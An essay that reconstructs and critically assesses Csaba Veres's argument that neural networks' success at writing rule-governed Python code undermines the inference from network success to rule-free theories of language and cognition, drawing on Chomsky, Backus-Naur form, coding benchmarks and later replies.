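# Csaba Veres's argument from programming code against eliminative neural models of cognition

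## The dispute over rules and neural networks

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence have worked from two rival pictures of intelligence. In one, thinking and speaking consist of applying rules to symbols. In the other, a large network of simple units learns from experience by adjusting the connections between them, without being given rules. Csaba Veres, an information scientist at the University of Bergen in Norway, argued that the success of neural networks at translating, answering questions and writing fluent prose does not favour the network picture, although it seems to. Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, granted that the networks work but rejected the conclusion others had drawn from their success, that a theory of language, or of cognition generally, can do without symbolic rules. The argument is a reductio, which rejects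 an assumption because it leads to a conclusion everyone knows to be false. It relies on the fact that the same networks write correct program code, and rules define what correct code is.

### What a language model does

A language model is a system that learns to predict the next word, or the next fragment of a word (a token), in a text. Formally it is a probability distribution over strings of words, and any such distribution breaks down into a chain of next-word predictions:

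P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". A system that can estimate how likely "ball" is after "the man hit the" can use such estimates to score whole sentences, and it can write sentences by repeatedly picking a likely next word.

Early language models estimated probabilities by counting how often sequences of words occurred. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig points out that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two needs a quadrillion probabilities, and that many of those three-word sequences have no data. Neural language models avoid this problem by turning each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and passing the vectors through layers of units with adjustable connection strengths. During training, an algorithm compares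 the network's prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error, without being given a definition of grammatical categories such as nouns.

### From Chomsky's grammar to Backus's notation

The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the rule-based picture of language its classic form in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). Chomsky treated a language as a set of sentences, and a grammar as a device that generates all the grammatical strings and none of the ungrammatical ones. A phrase structure grammar does this with rewrite rules, which build sentences out of nested parts. Chomsky's first example has six:

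1. Sentence → NP + VP
2. NP → T + N
3. VP → Verb + NP
4. T → the
5. N → man, ball, etc.
6. Verb → hit, took, etc.

NP stands for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and T for the article. Each arrow is an instruction to replace what stands on its left with what stands on its right. Starting from "Sentence", one derivation runs:

```
Sentence
NP  VP                    rule 1
T  N  VP                  rule 2
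T  N  Verb  NP            rule 3
T  N  Verb  T  N          rule 2
the  N  Verb  the  N      rule 4, twice
the  man  Verb  the  ball rule 5, twice
the  man  hit  the  ball  rule 6
```

The derivation also groups words into phrases. "Hit the ball" is a phrase because all of it comes from a single symbol, VP, while "man hit" is not a phrase because no single symbol produces it. With only the two nouns and two verbs listed, the rules produce eight sentences, including "the ball took the man", which is odd but grammatical.

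Rules that reintroduce their own left-hand symbol yield infinitely many strings. Chomsky's simple example pairs Z → ab with Z → aZb, which gives ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. A machine with finitely many internal states that produces words from left to right cannot generate exactly this set. Chomsky argued that English has the same kind of nesting, because an "either … or" sentence can sit inside an "if … then" sentence, which can sit inside another.

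Chomsky took such a grammar to describe competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of the language, as distinct from actual speech and writing with their slips and lapses of memory. Statistics seemed the wrong tool for describing competence. Any speaker can tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not. But presumably neither sequence had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would have to reject both on the same grounds.

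Programming languages acquired the same kind of grammar within a few years. John Backus, who had led the team behind the language Fortran at IBM, sat on the committee that designed its intended successor, Algol. Shasha and Lazere, in *John Backus*, recount how Backus grew frustrated with colleagues who described the new language in English, with examples. For a meeting in Paris in June 1959 Backus wrote a paper that used an exact notation instead. The Danish mathematician Peter Naur improved the notation and described all of Algol with it, and it became known as Backus-Naur form, or BNF. It writes "::=" for Chomsky's arrow, "|" for "or", and puts the names of categories in angle brackets. A BNF rule for conditional statements, which Veres takes from a standard textbook on compilers, looks like this:

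```
<statement> ::= if <expression> then <statement>
              | if <expression> then <statement> else <statement>
              | <other>
```

Since "statement" appears on both sides of the rule, conditionals can nest to any depth. Applying the first option and then the second inside it gives "if E₁ then if E₂ then S₁ else S₂". The opposite order gives the same string, but the "else" then belongs to the outer "if". Such ambiguity is acceptable in English but not in a programming language, so designers exclude it, for example by fixing the order in which the options are tried. The specification of Python 3.9 mixes BNF with a notation that fixes this order.

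Veres writes that Backus took inspiration from Chomsky, but Shasha and Lazere quote Backus as saying "I didn't know anything about Chomsky." They report that he instead credited the logician Emil Post, whose work he recalled from a course taught by Martin Davis. According to Davis's records, however, that course took place in 1960–61, after the Paris paper. The confusion does little to weaken Veres's argument, because linguistics and computing share a formalism regardless of who borrowed it from whom, and *The prehistory of generative grammar and Chomsky's debt to Emil Post* traces rewriting systems in general back to Post.

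The designers of a programming language define its grammar, and a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, rejects any code that the grammar does not generate. A grammar of English, by contrast, is a conjecture about what speakers know. Veres (2022) acknowledges this difference in *A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language*, writing that we know the grammar of a programming language perfectly, while the role of generative grammar in natural language is "merely a hypothesis".

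### Structure and similarity

A grammar is one example of a classical symbolic system, which operates on structured expressions by rules that apply to their structure, whatever their content. Veres gives the example of the logical rule that lets one infer "P" from "P and Q". The rule depends only on the form of the expression, two parts joined by "and", so it works the same way whether P is "it rained" or a three-page formula that nobody has written before.

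A neural network can produce the same answer in another way. Training on examples adjusts the network until an input that represents "P and Q" produces a state that represents "P". On Veres's account, this happens because the network's connection strengths match a statistical association in the training data, and no step depends on "P" being a part of "P and Q". Veres infers that the network would fail on complex formulas absent from its training, and that it would not go from P and Q, given separately, to "P and Q" unless it were also trained to do so. These are testable predictions about how trained networks behave, and they do not follow from the definition of a network.

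What the network has in place of structure is similarity. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, point out that a symbol in a logic-based system has no meaningful internal structure; its meaning lies in its relations to other symbols. "Tuesday" is no more like "Thursday" than it is like "turnip" until somebody adds an axiom that both are weekdays, and further rules about what holds of weekdays. In a network the two words become vectors, and because they turn up in similar sentences, training gives them similar vectors. The consequences follow from simple algebra. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, its responses to the two words differ by

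W·v(Tuesday) − W·v(Thursday) = W·(v(Tuesday) − v(Thursday))

which is small, for ordinary weights, when the vectors are close. So most of what the network learns about Tuesdays carries over to Thursdays without anyone asking for it. Bengio and colleagues call this automatic generalization and count it as the main advantage of vectors. They did not think it was enough. In 2021 they described deliberate step-by-step reasoning as an area still in its infancy for neural networks, and they wanted future networks to manipulate abstract variables, as symbolic systems do, while still computing with vectors.

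### Eliminative, implementational and revisionist networks

A neural network may use rules even if none are visible in it. A circuit diagram of a digital computer shows no rules either, even when the computer is proving theorems. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince made this point in a long critique of an early neural model of language by David Rumelhart and James McClelland. The model learned to turn English verbs into their past tenses. It handled both regular and irregular verbs, and while learning it made childlike mistakes such as "bringed". None of its units stood for a word, a rule or an exception. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children need not work out any rules to learn the past tense.

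Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, replied that a connectionist (neural network) model can relate to a symbolic theory in several ways. In implementational connectionism, the network carries out the operations of a symbolic system. Small networks perform elementary steps, such as matching an input against memory, and the connections between them mirror the structure of the rules. Explaining language then still requires grammar, just as explaining a computer requires describing its software.

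Eliminative connectionism is the view that neural networks explain cognition and that their parts do not map in any principled way onto the symbols and steps of a rule-based theory. On this view, rules are at most a convenient summary that may be wrong in special cases. Pinker and Prince stressed how sharp a break this would be, since nobody thinks of a program as an approximate description of what a computer does.

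They also described a range of positions in between, which they called "revisionist-symbol-processing connectionism". In these, the network does contain separable units with meanings, and one can predict its behaviour from their formal properties. But the units don't look much like the symbols a linguist would propose without studying the hardware. Research on networks would change our idea of symbol processing without showing that it doesn't happen.

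Veres adopts the eliminative and implementational categories but omits the revisionist one. Veres reasons that only an eliminative network competes with grammar, because an implementational one is fully compatible with it and so "theoretically uninteresting". Including the revisionist option makes the choice less clear-cut, because a network with its own unfamiliar symbols would vindicate symbols in general, but linguists might still have to rewrite their grammars.

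Pinker and Prince called language a crucial test case and judged that the past-tense model failed it because it could not represent certain words, could learn rules that no human language has, and never mastered the past tense. Their defence of rules relied on networks being bad at language.

### Why neural success persuaded people

The people Veres argues against do not all hold the same view. In a passage Veres quotes from *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Christopher Manning and Hinrich Schütze (1999) hold that cognition in general and language in particular are "best formalized as probabilistic processes". Yet the part of the book on grammar has a chapter on probabilistic context-free grammars, which keep the rules of a phrase structure grammar and attach a probability to each. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities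 of the rules it uses. If each noun and each verb in Chomsky's example has a probability of one half, "the man hit the ball" has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight.

Norvig likewise keeps syntactic trees but objects to grammar that classes sentences only as grammatical or ungrammatical. His essay answers remarks Chomsky made at a 2011 MIT symposium, where Chomsky complained that statistical researchers count approximating "unanalyzed data" as success. Norvig replies that engineering success "shows that something is working right", and so is evidence, though not proof, of a scientifically successful model. He also argues from his own experience of spending about 14 years trying to make language models work with logical rules before switching to statistical methods. He saw everyone around him make the same switch and nobody go the other way.

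The rest of the case concerns language itself. A listener has to guess what a speaker most likely meant from a noisy signal, which is a problem about probabilities. Grammaticality also comes in degrees. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, yet someone wrote "It quaked her bowels", and a grammar without probabilities must either dismiss the sentence as an error or change its rules and allow many bad ones. Norvig accepts Chomsky's proof that simple word chains cannot capture all of English, but reports that even a crude statistical model trained on text from 1800 to 1954 rates the grammatical version of the "colourless green ideas" sentence about 10,000 times more probable than the reversed one. That result refutes Chomsky's claim that statistics must treat the two alike, but it does not show that speakers consult statistics.

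Norvig compares two ways to find the number of handshakes when n judges all shake hands with one another. One is the formula n(n − 1)/2, and the other is a table that lists the answer for every n from 0 to 9. He calls these the same theory because they describe the same function, but grants that the formula would be more useful if Congress added a tenth judge. In the neuroscientist David Marr's terms, the formula and the table agree at the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves, but differ at the algorithmic level, which concerns how the system solves it. Success at a task is direct evidence only about the computational level.

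Geoffrey Hinton went furthest. In a 2019 lecture in Phoenix for the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, he called machine translation "the final nail in the coffin" of symbolic AI (*Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*). Translation turns symbols into other symbols, so it should have been ideal for a symbolic system. But the method that won, which researchers at Google and in Montreal introduced in 2014, uses one network to turn a sentence into a single large vector and another to turn that vector into a sentence in the other language. Hinton found its success all the more telling because linguists had insisted that nobody could learn a language without prior knowledge, and these networks start from random connection strengths.

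Hinton admitted that he had caricatured the two camps, and said that neural networks could not yet explain reasoning. But he also made the eliminative claim in the lecture, saying that in the biological approach, which he championed, internal representations are "nothing at all like language". In some tension with this claim, he said that the newer translation networks learn "a whole lot of grammar" from data, with parts of speech in the early layers and the reference of pronouns in later ones. Every neural network has big vectors inside, including one that implements a grammar, so the success of machine translation does not by itself show whether the successful networks implement one.

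## Veres's argument from code

Veres replies to Hinton and the others by taking the reasoning that persuaded them and applying it to programming languages, whose rules nobody disputes. The reply does not require looking inside a network. In the earliest version of the argument, *Language Models are not Models of Language* (2021), Veres writes that if networks explain natural language then, "in the absence of counter arguments", they should also explain programming languages. Veres calls that result absurd, because a programming language's grammar defines its syntax.

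Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. If a non-symbolic network succeeds with a language, that language is not symbolic, whichever language it is.
2. Neural networks succeed with Python.
3. These networks are non-symbolic.
4. So Python is not symbolic.

A language counts as symbolic here if exact rules for structured expressions define its correct strings, and a network counts as symbolic if it carries out such rules. Step 4 is false because Python's designers wrote down its rules. Steps 1 to 3 together entail step 4, so at least one of them must also be false. One could deny that networks succeed with Python or that they are non-symbolic, but Veres rejects step 1, the inference from a network's success to the absence of rules.

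The words "whichever language it is" extend step 1 to code. Hinton was talking about translation between human languages and never said that the same inference holds for Python. Veres makes that generalisation, asks opponents for a reason to treat code differently, and reports seeing none. Anyone who can name a relevant difference between Python and English can still accept step 1 for human languages alone.

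Veres's own wording differs slightly from this reconstruction. Veres begins by assuming, in order to refute it, that networks are good explanatory models of natural language. A strict reductio would end by rejecting that assumption. Veres instead draws the more modest and more easily defended conclusion that successful networks cannot be used as evidence against phrase structure grammar.

If neural networks can succeed with a programming language, which certainly has symbolic rules, then their success with English is not evidence that English lacks such rules. It doesn't show that English has them either, so linguists still have to argue for grammar from their own evidence, such as speakers' judgements about which sentences are acceptable.

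### If the network has learned the grammar

The obvious way to keep step 1 is to reject step 3 and say that a network trained on enough code ends up implementing Python's grammar. Veres finds a hint of this view in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, where Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) wrote that nobody needs to encode a programming language's grammar in these models because "they learn it from data". In context, this is a point about engineering. Older program-writing systems often used a built-in grammar to construct a program's syntax tree, whereas a language model produces one token after another. The remark leaves open what the model has inside it when it produces grammatical code.

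Veres answers with a dilemma, stated most clearly in the 2022 précis. If the network has learned Python's grammar, it is an implementational network and so not a rival to grammar. Nor does it explain why some strings are valid Python and others are not, since the grammar already determines that. If the network has only learned statistical properties of its training data and extrapolates from them, it mimics a formal system without having the system's rules, and it could mimic a rule-governed English in the same way. In either case, the network's success is not evidence against grammar.

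So Veres still has an argument against the opponents of grammar even if step 3 is wrong. Rejecting that step avoids the contradiction, but it also leaves them without an example of a non-symbolic network.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a single network implements Python's grammar when it writes Python but does something quite different when it writes English. In that case, its success with code would not be a counterexample to step 1, and its success with English would still be that of a non-symbolic system. Veres sees no reason to think that the network handles the two differently, "in the absence of arguments to the contrary", but whether it does is an empirical question about the network's internal workings.

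The précis also concedes that a network which had learned a grammar would be interesting for its ability to learn rules without explicit instruction. This fits awkwardly with Veres's dismissal of implementational networks. Such an ability would matter because linguists have long argued over whether a learner needs grammatical knowledge in advance. However, it bears on where rules come from, not on the eliminative claim that there are no rules.

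### The code evidence of 2021

For step 2, Veres relied mainly on three sets of programming problems that researchers published between May and August 2021. In each, a model reads a problem in English and writes a Python program, and the researchers run the program against test cases. A program can fail by giving wrong answers or by not being legal Python. Veres's argument depends on the rate of illegal programs, because a grammar defines only which programs are legal.

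The hardest set was APPS. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from websites for programming practice and competitions and kept half for testing. Their best model was GPT-Neo, an openly available language model with 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). It solved 3.9% of the introductory problems, none of the competition problems and 1.12% overall (56 of 5,000). Yet only about 3% of its programs for the introductory problems contained syntax errors, such as unbalanced brackets or missing colons. Veres puts the error rate for the competition problems at about 5%; Hendrycks and colleagues show that rate only in a chart. Veres also reprints a program by a different model that was supposed to count pairs of sorted arrays and fails every test, although it is valid Python.

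The much larger GPT-3 had no further training on code or on these problems. It solved three of the 5,000, and about 59% of its programs for the introductory problems had syntax errors. Veres takes the remaining 41% as a sign that the model could produce some correct syntax "after just a few exposures", meaning the two worked examples in its prompt. This is doubtful, because Hendrycks and colleagues thought GPT-3 might have memorised one of its three solutions during its original training, which it could have done only if that training included code.

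Austin and colleagues designed an easier set, the Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), with 974 tasks for beginners and a median solution length of five lines. Their models ranged from 244 million to 137 billion parameters. The training data came from the web and included question-and-answer sites and tutorials that contained code, but no dedicated collection of source code. Given 80 attempts at each test problem, the largest model passed the tests at least once on 59.6% of the problems, but only about 17% of its individual attempts passed.

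The syntax figures for MBPP are rougher than Veres suggests. Veres writes that the smallest models produced correct syntax about 80% of the time and the larger ones over 90%. Austin and colleagues give the 80% figure in their text but show the rates for larger models only in a chart. They report that over 63% of the largest model's failures were legal programs that ran but gave wrong answers, so syntax errors, type errors and crashes together made up at most about 31% of all its attempts. This is compatible with Veres's figure of over 90% but doesn't establish it. In the same passage, they write that type errors and other syntax errors account for most of the smallest model's attempts, which is hard to reconcile with 80% correct syntax.

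Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the third set, HumanEval, together with OpenAI's Codex, a language model that they trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub. HumanEval has 164 problems, all written by hand so that the solutions would not already be on GitHub. For each problem the researchers generated n = 200 programs, counted the number c that passed the tests, and estimated the chance that at least one of k programs drawn at random would pass:

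pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score depends heavily on k. If two of the 200 programs work, the problem scores 1% at k = 1 and about 75% at k = 100. The 12-billion-parameter Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred. A model of the same size without the extra training on code solved none of the problems in one attempt. Codex-S, which was trained further on correct standalone functions, scored 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with a hundred.

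Veres mixes up some of these numbers. The December 2021 version attributes Codex's 46.8% and 72.3% to Codex-S. In the précis, he cites Chen and colleagues for the claim that Codex produces functionally correct code on "up to 60%" of problems and correct syntax in over 90% of cases. Their main text gives no rate of correct syntax, and the two figures look much more like the MBPP results. The direct evidence on syntax therefore comes from APPS and MBPP, and the firmest number is GPT-Neo's 3%.

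In 2021, neural networks usually wrote legal Python, but the code often did the wrong thing. When Chen and colleagues strung together simple instructions such as "convert the string to lowercase", each extra instruction cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. Veres concluded that the models' knowledge of semantics, of what code does, was "either absent or very limited". This didn't undermine his argument, which required only that the code be legal. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. This strengthens step 2, since a critic can no longer object that the programs merely look right.

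### Does a grammar define Python?

Step 4 is absurd only if rules define Python. Veres makes the more specific claim that phrase structure grammars determine the syntax of programming languages, but strictly speaking this is not true of Python.

Since version 3.9, Python has used a parsing expression grammar, in which the options in a rule have a fixed order and the parser tries the second only if the first fails. In *PEP 617*, which proposed this change, van Rossum, Galindo Salgado and Nikolaou (2020) admitted that the old grammar file did not correctly describe the set of valid Python programs. One of its rules allowed invalid expressions like `[x for x in y] := [1,2,3]`, which a later stage of processing had to reject.

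The new grammar does not capture everything either. In Python's *Full Grammar specification*, the rules for a function's parameters require a series of names but do not require the names to differ. The grammar therefore accepts `def f(x, x)`, which Python rejects as a syntax error.

The difficulty is general and almost as old as Backus's notation. Floyd (1962), in *On the nonexistence of a phrase structure grammar for ALGOL 60*, proved that no grammar of this type could completely define Algol 60, which Naur had used the notation to describe. Many languages require a program to declare a variable before using it, so the name in the declaration must match the name in the later statement. In a phrase structure grammar of the kind used for programming languages, each symbol expands independently of the symbols around it, so no rule can force the symbols for the declared name and the used name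 to produce the same name. If the list of names were fixed, one could write a separate rule for each, but programmers can invent names of any length.

Compiler writers usually leave such requirements out of the grammar and check them separately. According to teaching notes from Loyola Marymount University, whether to call violations "static semantic errors" or "context-sensitive syntax errors" is "really up to you". Veres's choice of label slightly affects the evidence. One of Veres's early examples is a network that the researcher Andrej Karpathy used to generate C code and LaTeX, a typesetting language. Veres classifies its mistakes as mainly semantic, including undefined variables and a block that opens as a "proof" and closes as a "lemma". Someone who called these syntax errors would rate the network's grasp of syntax lower.

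The argument still holds if its premise is weakened slightly. It needs exact rules that apply to structured expressions, but they need not be phrase structure rules. A parsing expression grammar meets this condition, and so does a phrase structure grammar with a separate check on names. Formal rules can also handle the matching of names. Okhotin (2020), in *Describing the syntax of programming languages using conjunctive and Boolean grammars*, added "and" and "not" to ordinary grammar rules and wrote a complete grammar for a small programming language, including the requirement to declare variables and functions before using them.

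With the weaker premise, the argument supports symbolic rules in general, but the parallel between Python and Chomsky's grammars is less close. A simpler language would restore the parallel. For example, arithmetic expressions with nested brackets have an exact phrase structure grammar, and a network that writes them correctly creates the same contradiction.

### From language to cognition, and from failure to success

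Veres changed the argument between December 2021 and its journal publication in 2022. In the December version, the sentence containing the reductio describes networks only as "explanatory theories". That assumption alone leads to no absurdity, because a network that had learned Python's grammar might be a good theory of Python. Other passages make clear that Veres means eliminative networks, and the 2022 version adds the word "eliminative" to the statement of the argument itself. The theory under attack then explicitly includes the claim that there are no rules, and Python is a counterexample to that claim.

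The 2022 version also widens the claim from language to cognition. If success without rules never shows that rules are absent, that principle applies to vision and planning as well as language. But the example of code adds no further support for the wider claim. Someone who thinks networks have shown that vision works without rules can set the general principle aside and argue about vision alone, and Veres has no visual counterpart to Python, which everyone knows runs on explicit rules.

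Veres expected the argument to last longer than the most famous attack on neural networks, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). Minsky and Papert proved that the simple networks of their day could not perform certain tasks. The smallest case is "exclusive or", where a unit must respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the unit responds when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ, with each input x equal to 0 or 1. The task then requires:

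- no response to (0, 0), so θ ≥ 0
- a response to (1, 0) and to (0, 1), so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ
- no response to (1, 1), so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The two middle conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. The proof is still correct, but a network with one more layer of units performs the task easily. Veres writes that the book drastically reduced research on neural networks for decades, until more sophisticated networks overcame the limits it described.

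Pinker and Prince's critique of the past-tense model relied on what the network got wrong, so better networks could weaken it. Veres's argument starts from what networks get right, so each improvement in code generation strengthens it. Veres says that modern networks fail to transform the theory of cognition "from the opposite perspective" to their predecessors. In Veres's account, the old networks modelled language too badly to be informative, while the new ones imitate so well that they would look the same whether or not rules lay behind the behaviour.

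That protects the argument against better networks, though not against a good reason to treat Python and English differently. It doesn't protect everything else in Veres's papers. The December version dwells on the models' inability to predict what a program will output, Codex's trouble with chained instructions, and poor results in tests of reasoning. These observations could go out of date, as *Perceptrons* did.

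Veres also concludes that "language model" is a misleading name and that "corpus model" would be better, a corpus being the text a model learns from. These systems' performance depends heavily on their training texts, which developers filter for quality, often by their resemblance to Wikipedia. Veres finds this inconsistent for anyone who, like Norvig, wants a science of how people actually use language, because a preference for edited and grammatical prose may bring grammaticality in "by the back door". The new name would also make bias less surprising, since it would locate the bias in what people have written and not in the language. This is a reasonable reminder of where the models come from, but it does not follow from the reductio, and the name suggests more copying than the code evidence supports. Austin and colleagues found training documents containing more than half the lines of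 the reference solution for only 32 of their 974 problems.

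## Whether success on code changes what success on language shows

Veres's reductio works against anyone who infers, as Hinton did, from a network's success with language that language has no rules. But the success of neural networks can threaten symbolic theories without that inference. A main reason for thinking that the mind runs on symbols was that people can do things networks apparently could not. If networks can now do them too, that reason is weaker, even though Python has rules.

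### Losing the evidence for symbols

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, make this case by examining three abilities that people have taken as signs of symbols in the mind. One is compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system guarantees this because it builds both sentences with the same rule, but a network might learn only one of them. The other two abilities are productivity, the ability to handle new structures, and learning quickly from a few examples.

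Language models now show a good deal of all three. They can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a syntactic structure found in none of its training sentences. Networks can also learn simple formal languages from a few examples if they are first trained on many small learning problems, a method called meta-learning. Griffiths and colleagues add that language models are increasingly fluent in programming languages, which they call "paradigmatic symbolic systems".

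They admit that changes in capitalisation or spelling can still alter a model's behaviour, and that models need trillions of words where a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. But people are not perfectly systematic either. For example, knowledge of the world interferes with both people's and language models' judgments of whether an argument is logically valid. A network that only approximates a symbolic system may therefore describe human thinking better than the symbolic system itself.

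Griffiths and colleagues count fluency in code as evidence for networks, while Veres uses it to discount what networks have achieved. The two uses are compatible, because Griffiths and colleagues keep symbols at Marr's computational level. On their view, a grammar can correctly describe the problem that speakers or networks solve without describing how they solve it. They also stress that networks show humanlike abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced. They dispute the evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. They argue that anyone who wants to put symbols there now needs new evidence, or needs to show that the networks themselves implement symbols. They do not discuss Veres, and the reductio does not refute them, since they never infer from a network's success that a language has no rules.

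### A worked example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows how this reasoning differs from Hinton's. All the probabilities here are invented. Let R be the hypothesis that speakers' knowledge of English consists of symbolic rules, and suppose that R starts at even odds. Bayes' rule gives its probability after some evidence E:

P(R | E) = P(R) × P(E | R) / [P(R) × P(E | R) + P(not R) × P(E | not R)]

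Let E be the discovery that a network without rules can write good English. Someone might have thought this unlikely if English depends on rules (0.2) and almost certain if it does not (0.95). The discovery then counts heavily against rules:

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

Veres's argument can be put in numerical form. Python certainly depends on rules, and networks write it well, which suggests that 0.2 was far too low. If 0.9 is closer, the same calculation gives 0.49, so the discovery makes almost no difference.

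The old case for symbols started from different evidence, human fluency. Suppose someone gave human fluency a probability of 0.9 if speakers have rules and 0.1 if they do not. Starting again from even odds, fluency raises the probability of rules to 0.90. But a network without rules has turned out to be fluent, which suggests that 0.1 was too low. If 0.8 is more reasonable, the probability of rules falls to 0.53.

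Veres's argument does not stop this fall, and code may add to it. If a network without rules can produce Python, where one missing bracket makes a program invalid, it becomes easier to believe that a brain without rules could produce English. A network's high performance therefore affects how strongly human performance supports theories of natural language, and Veres goes too far in calling it "irrelevant" to them.

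Rules lose only the support they had gained from human fluency, so their probability returns roughly to where it started. It would fall below even odds only if fluency were more likely without rules than with them. The loss also depends on the network having no rules. If it implements a grammar, there is no reason to raise the 0.1.

### Language models as theories

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, makes the bolder claim that language models are themselves theories of language. Piantadosi compares them to a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance, and who writes one equation to cover both:

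F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

If α = 1 the first law holds, and if α = 0 the second does. Finding the α that best fits the measured forces is a way of choosing between the theories. Piantadosi thinks training a language model likewise chooses from an enormous space of possible theories. The result is hard to read because it consists of billions of numbers, but he says the theory is "certainly in there".

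The equation also shows where this method can fail. At r = 2 the two laws predict forces of 1/2 and 1/4, so a measurement can decide between them. At r = 1 both predict a force of 1, so every value of α fits equally well, however many measurements are made. Fluent text may be like measurements at r = 1. If a system with rules and a system without them produce the same sentences, a good fit to those sentences cannot show which system a speaker resembles. Other data, such as reaction times and patterns of error, might show this, and Griffiths and colleagues want future comparisons to include them.

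Piantadosi's argument is stronger when he treats the models as demonstrations of what is possible. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition had claimed that a learner needs particular grammatical principles from the start. Language models learned to use pronouns and form questions without anyone building those principles in. Veres's argument doesn't affect this point, which concerns only where rules come from. Piantadosi is also not consistently eliminative. He thinks trained models represent hierarchy and probably contain some hard constraints, such as those on word order. That would count against Chomsky's account of grammar while allowing structure of another kind.

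### A specification and a hypothesis about minds

The more Python resembles English, the more success on code should raise the 0.2 in the first calculation. Python's rules are a published specification, while a grammar of English is a hypothesis about speakers' minds. Someone who thinks this difference makes Python a poor guide to English might raise the 0.2 only to 0.5, which would leave the probability of rules at 0.34.

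In online discussions in 2022, Veres replied that Python is useful because we wrote it and know how it works, whereas nobody knows how human cognition works. If a model's success on code misleads us about how Python works, we should not trust its success on language to show how human cognition works.

Veres illustrated the authority of the specification with a construction that Python gained in version 3.8. It lets a programmer assign a value inside a condition:

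```
if (n := len(a)) > 10:
```

A model trained only on older code would have no examples of this use of `:=` and no way to know that it is legal. A programmer can look up the grammar and see that it allows `:=` there but not `=`. But Veres conceded that many programmers never consult the grammar and instead copy the form of a few examples.

This concession matters because, although the Python specification certainly describes the language, it does not show that programmers write code by applying its rules. The specification is therefore an imperfect parallel to a grammar in a speaker's mind.

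A closer parallel is Python's parser, the part that checks whether a program is legal. The parser applies rules that anyone can read in its code. If a network without rules learned to sort legal programs from illegal ones just as accurately, nobody would conclude that the parser had no rules. By the same reasoning, a network that matches a speaker's judgements about English does not show that the speaker has no rules. This version of the argument compares two working systems, so the difference between a specification and a mechanism no longer counts against it, but it still gives no evidence that speakers resemble parsers.

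### Brains and the replies from LeCun and Manning

In the same discussions, one reader objected that Veres's reasoning would apply equally to brains. A brain is also a mass of neurons with no visible rules, and it produces human intelligence. By the same reasoning, the brain's success should show that human intelligence is not symbolic.

Veres answered that the reductio is specifically about Python, and that we know how Python works but not how the brain does. When the reader pointed out that humans made Python, Veres replied that they could do so because they are capable of symbolic thought. He accepted that artificial networks can also carry out symbolic computations, and said that some early ones did, with individual units standing for individual variables. He thought this was very difficult for modern networks because they spread each representation over many units. Veres said he had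 no biological explanation for how brains manage it, but he pointed to differences between brains and artificial networks. For example, he said that backpropagation, which trains artificial networks by passing errors backwards through their layers, does not occur in the brain.

The comparison with brains helps the reductio. If neurons can carry out rules, the fact that the brain is a neural network doesn't show that language lacks rules. But the comparison also weakens the premise that today's networks are non-symbolic. Backpropagation makes them learn differently from brains, but systems that learn differently can still perform the same operations. Veres's later forecast about the limits of AI needs a stronger contrast between brains and networks than his claim about grammar does.

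Veres also put the argument to Yann LeCun and Christopher Manning on Twitter. He reports that LeCun called it "ridiculous", which Veres took as a sign that LeCun had no winning reply. He says Manning took it seriously but left the discussion once Veres had shown that Manning's position could not win. These reactions are weak evidence of whether the argument is sound.

LeCun had a better answer available in an essay he wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning. As Veres describes it, they treat symbols largely as a cultural invention that people use to coordinate their activities, and they hold that networks can learn to use symbols without built-in rules. On that view, we would expect Python to be symbolic, and we can infer little from its existence about the minds that use it. Veres can reply that the same might be true of English, since the language could have rules even if the network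 that imitates it has none. But that reply defends rules only as part of a public language, while Chomsky's claim was about minds.

### Similar conclusions without code

Several linguists deny, for reasons unrelated to code, that a system's performance shows how it works. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) reply to Piantadosi, not Veres, but their reasoning bears directly on the reductio. They borrow the example of two clocks that look identical from the outside, one digital and one analogue. Knowing how the first works does not tell you how the second does. Similarly, birds fly as planes do but don't burn jet fuel, and a student who cheats can get the same mark as one who understands the material.

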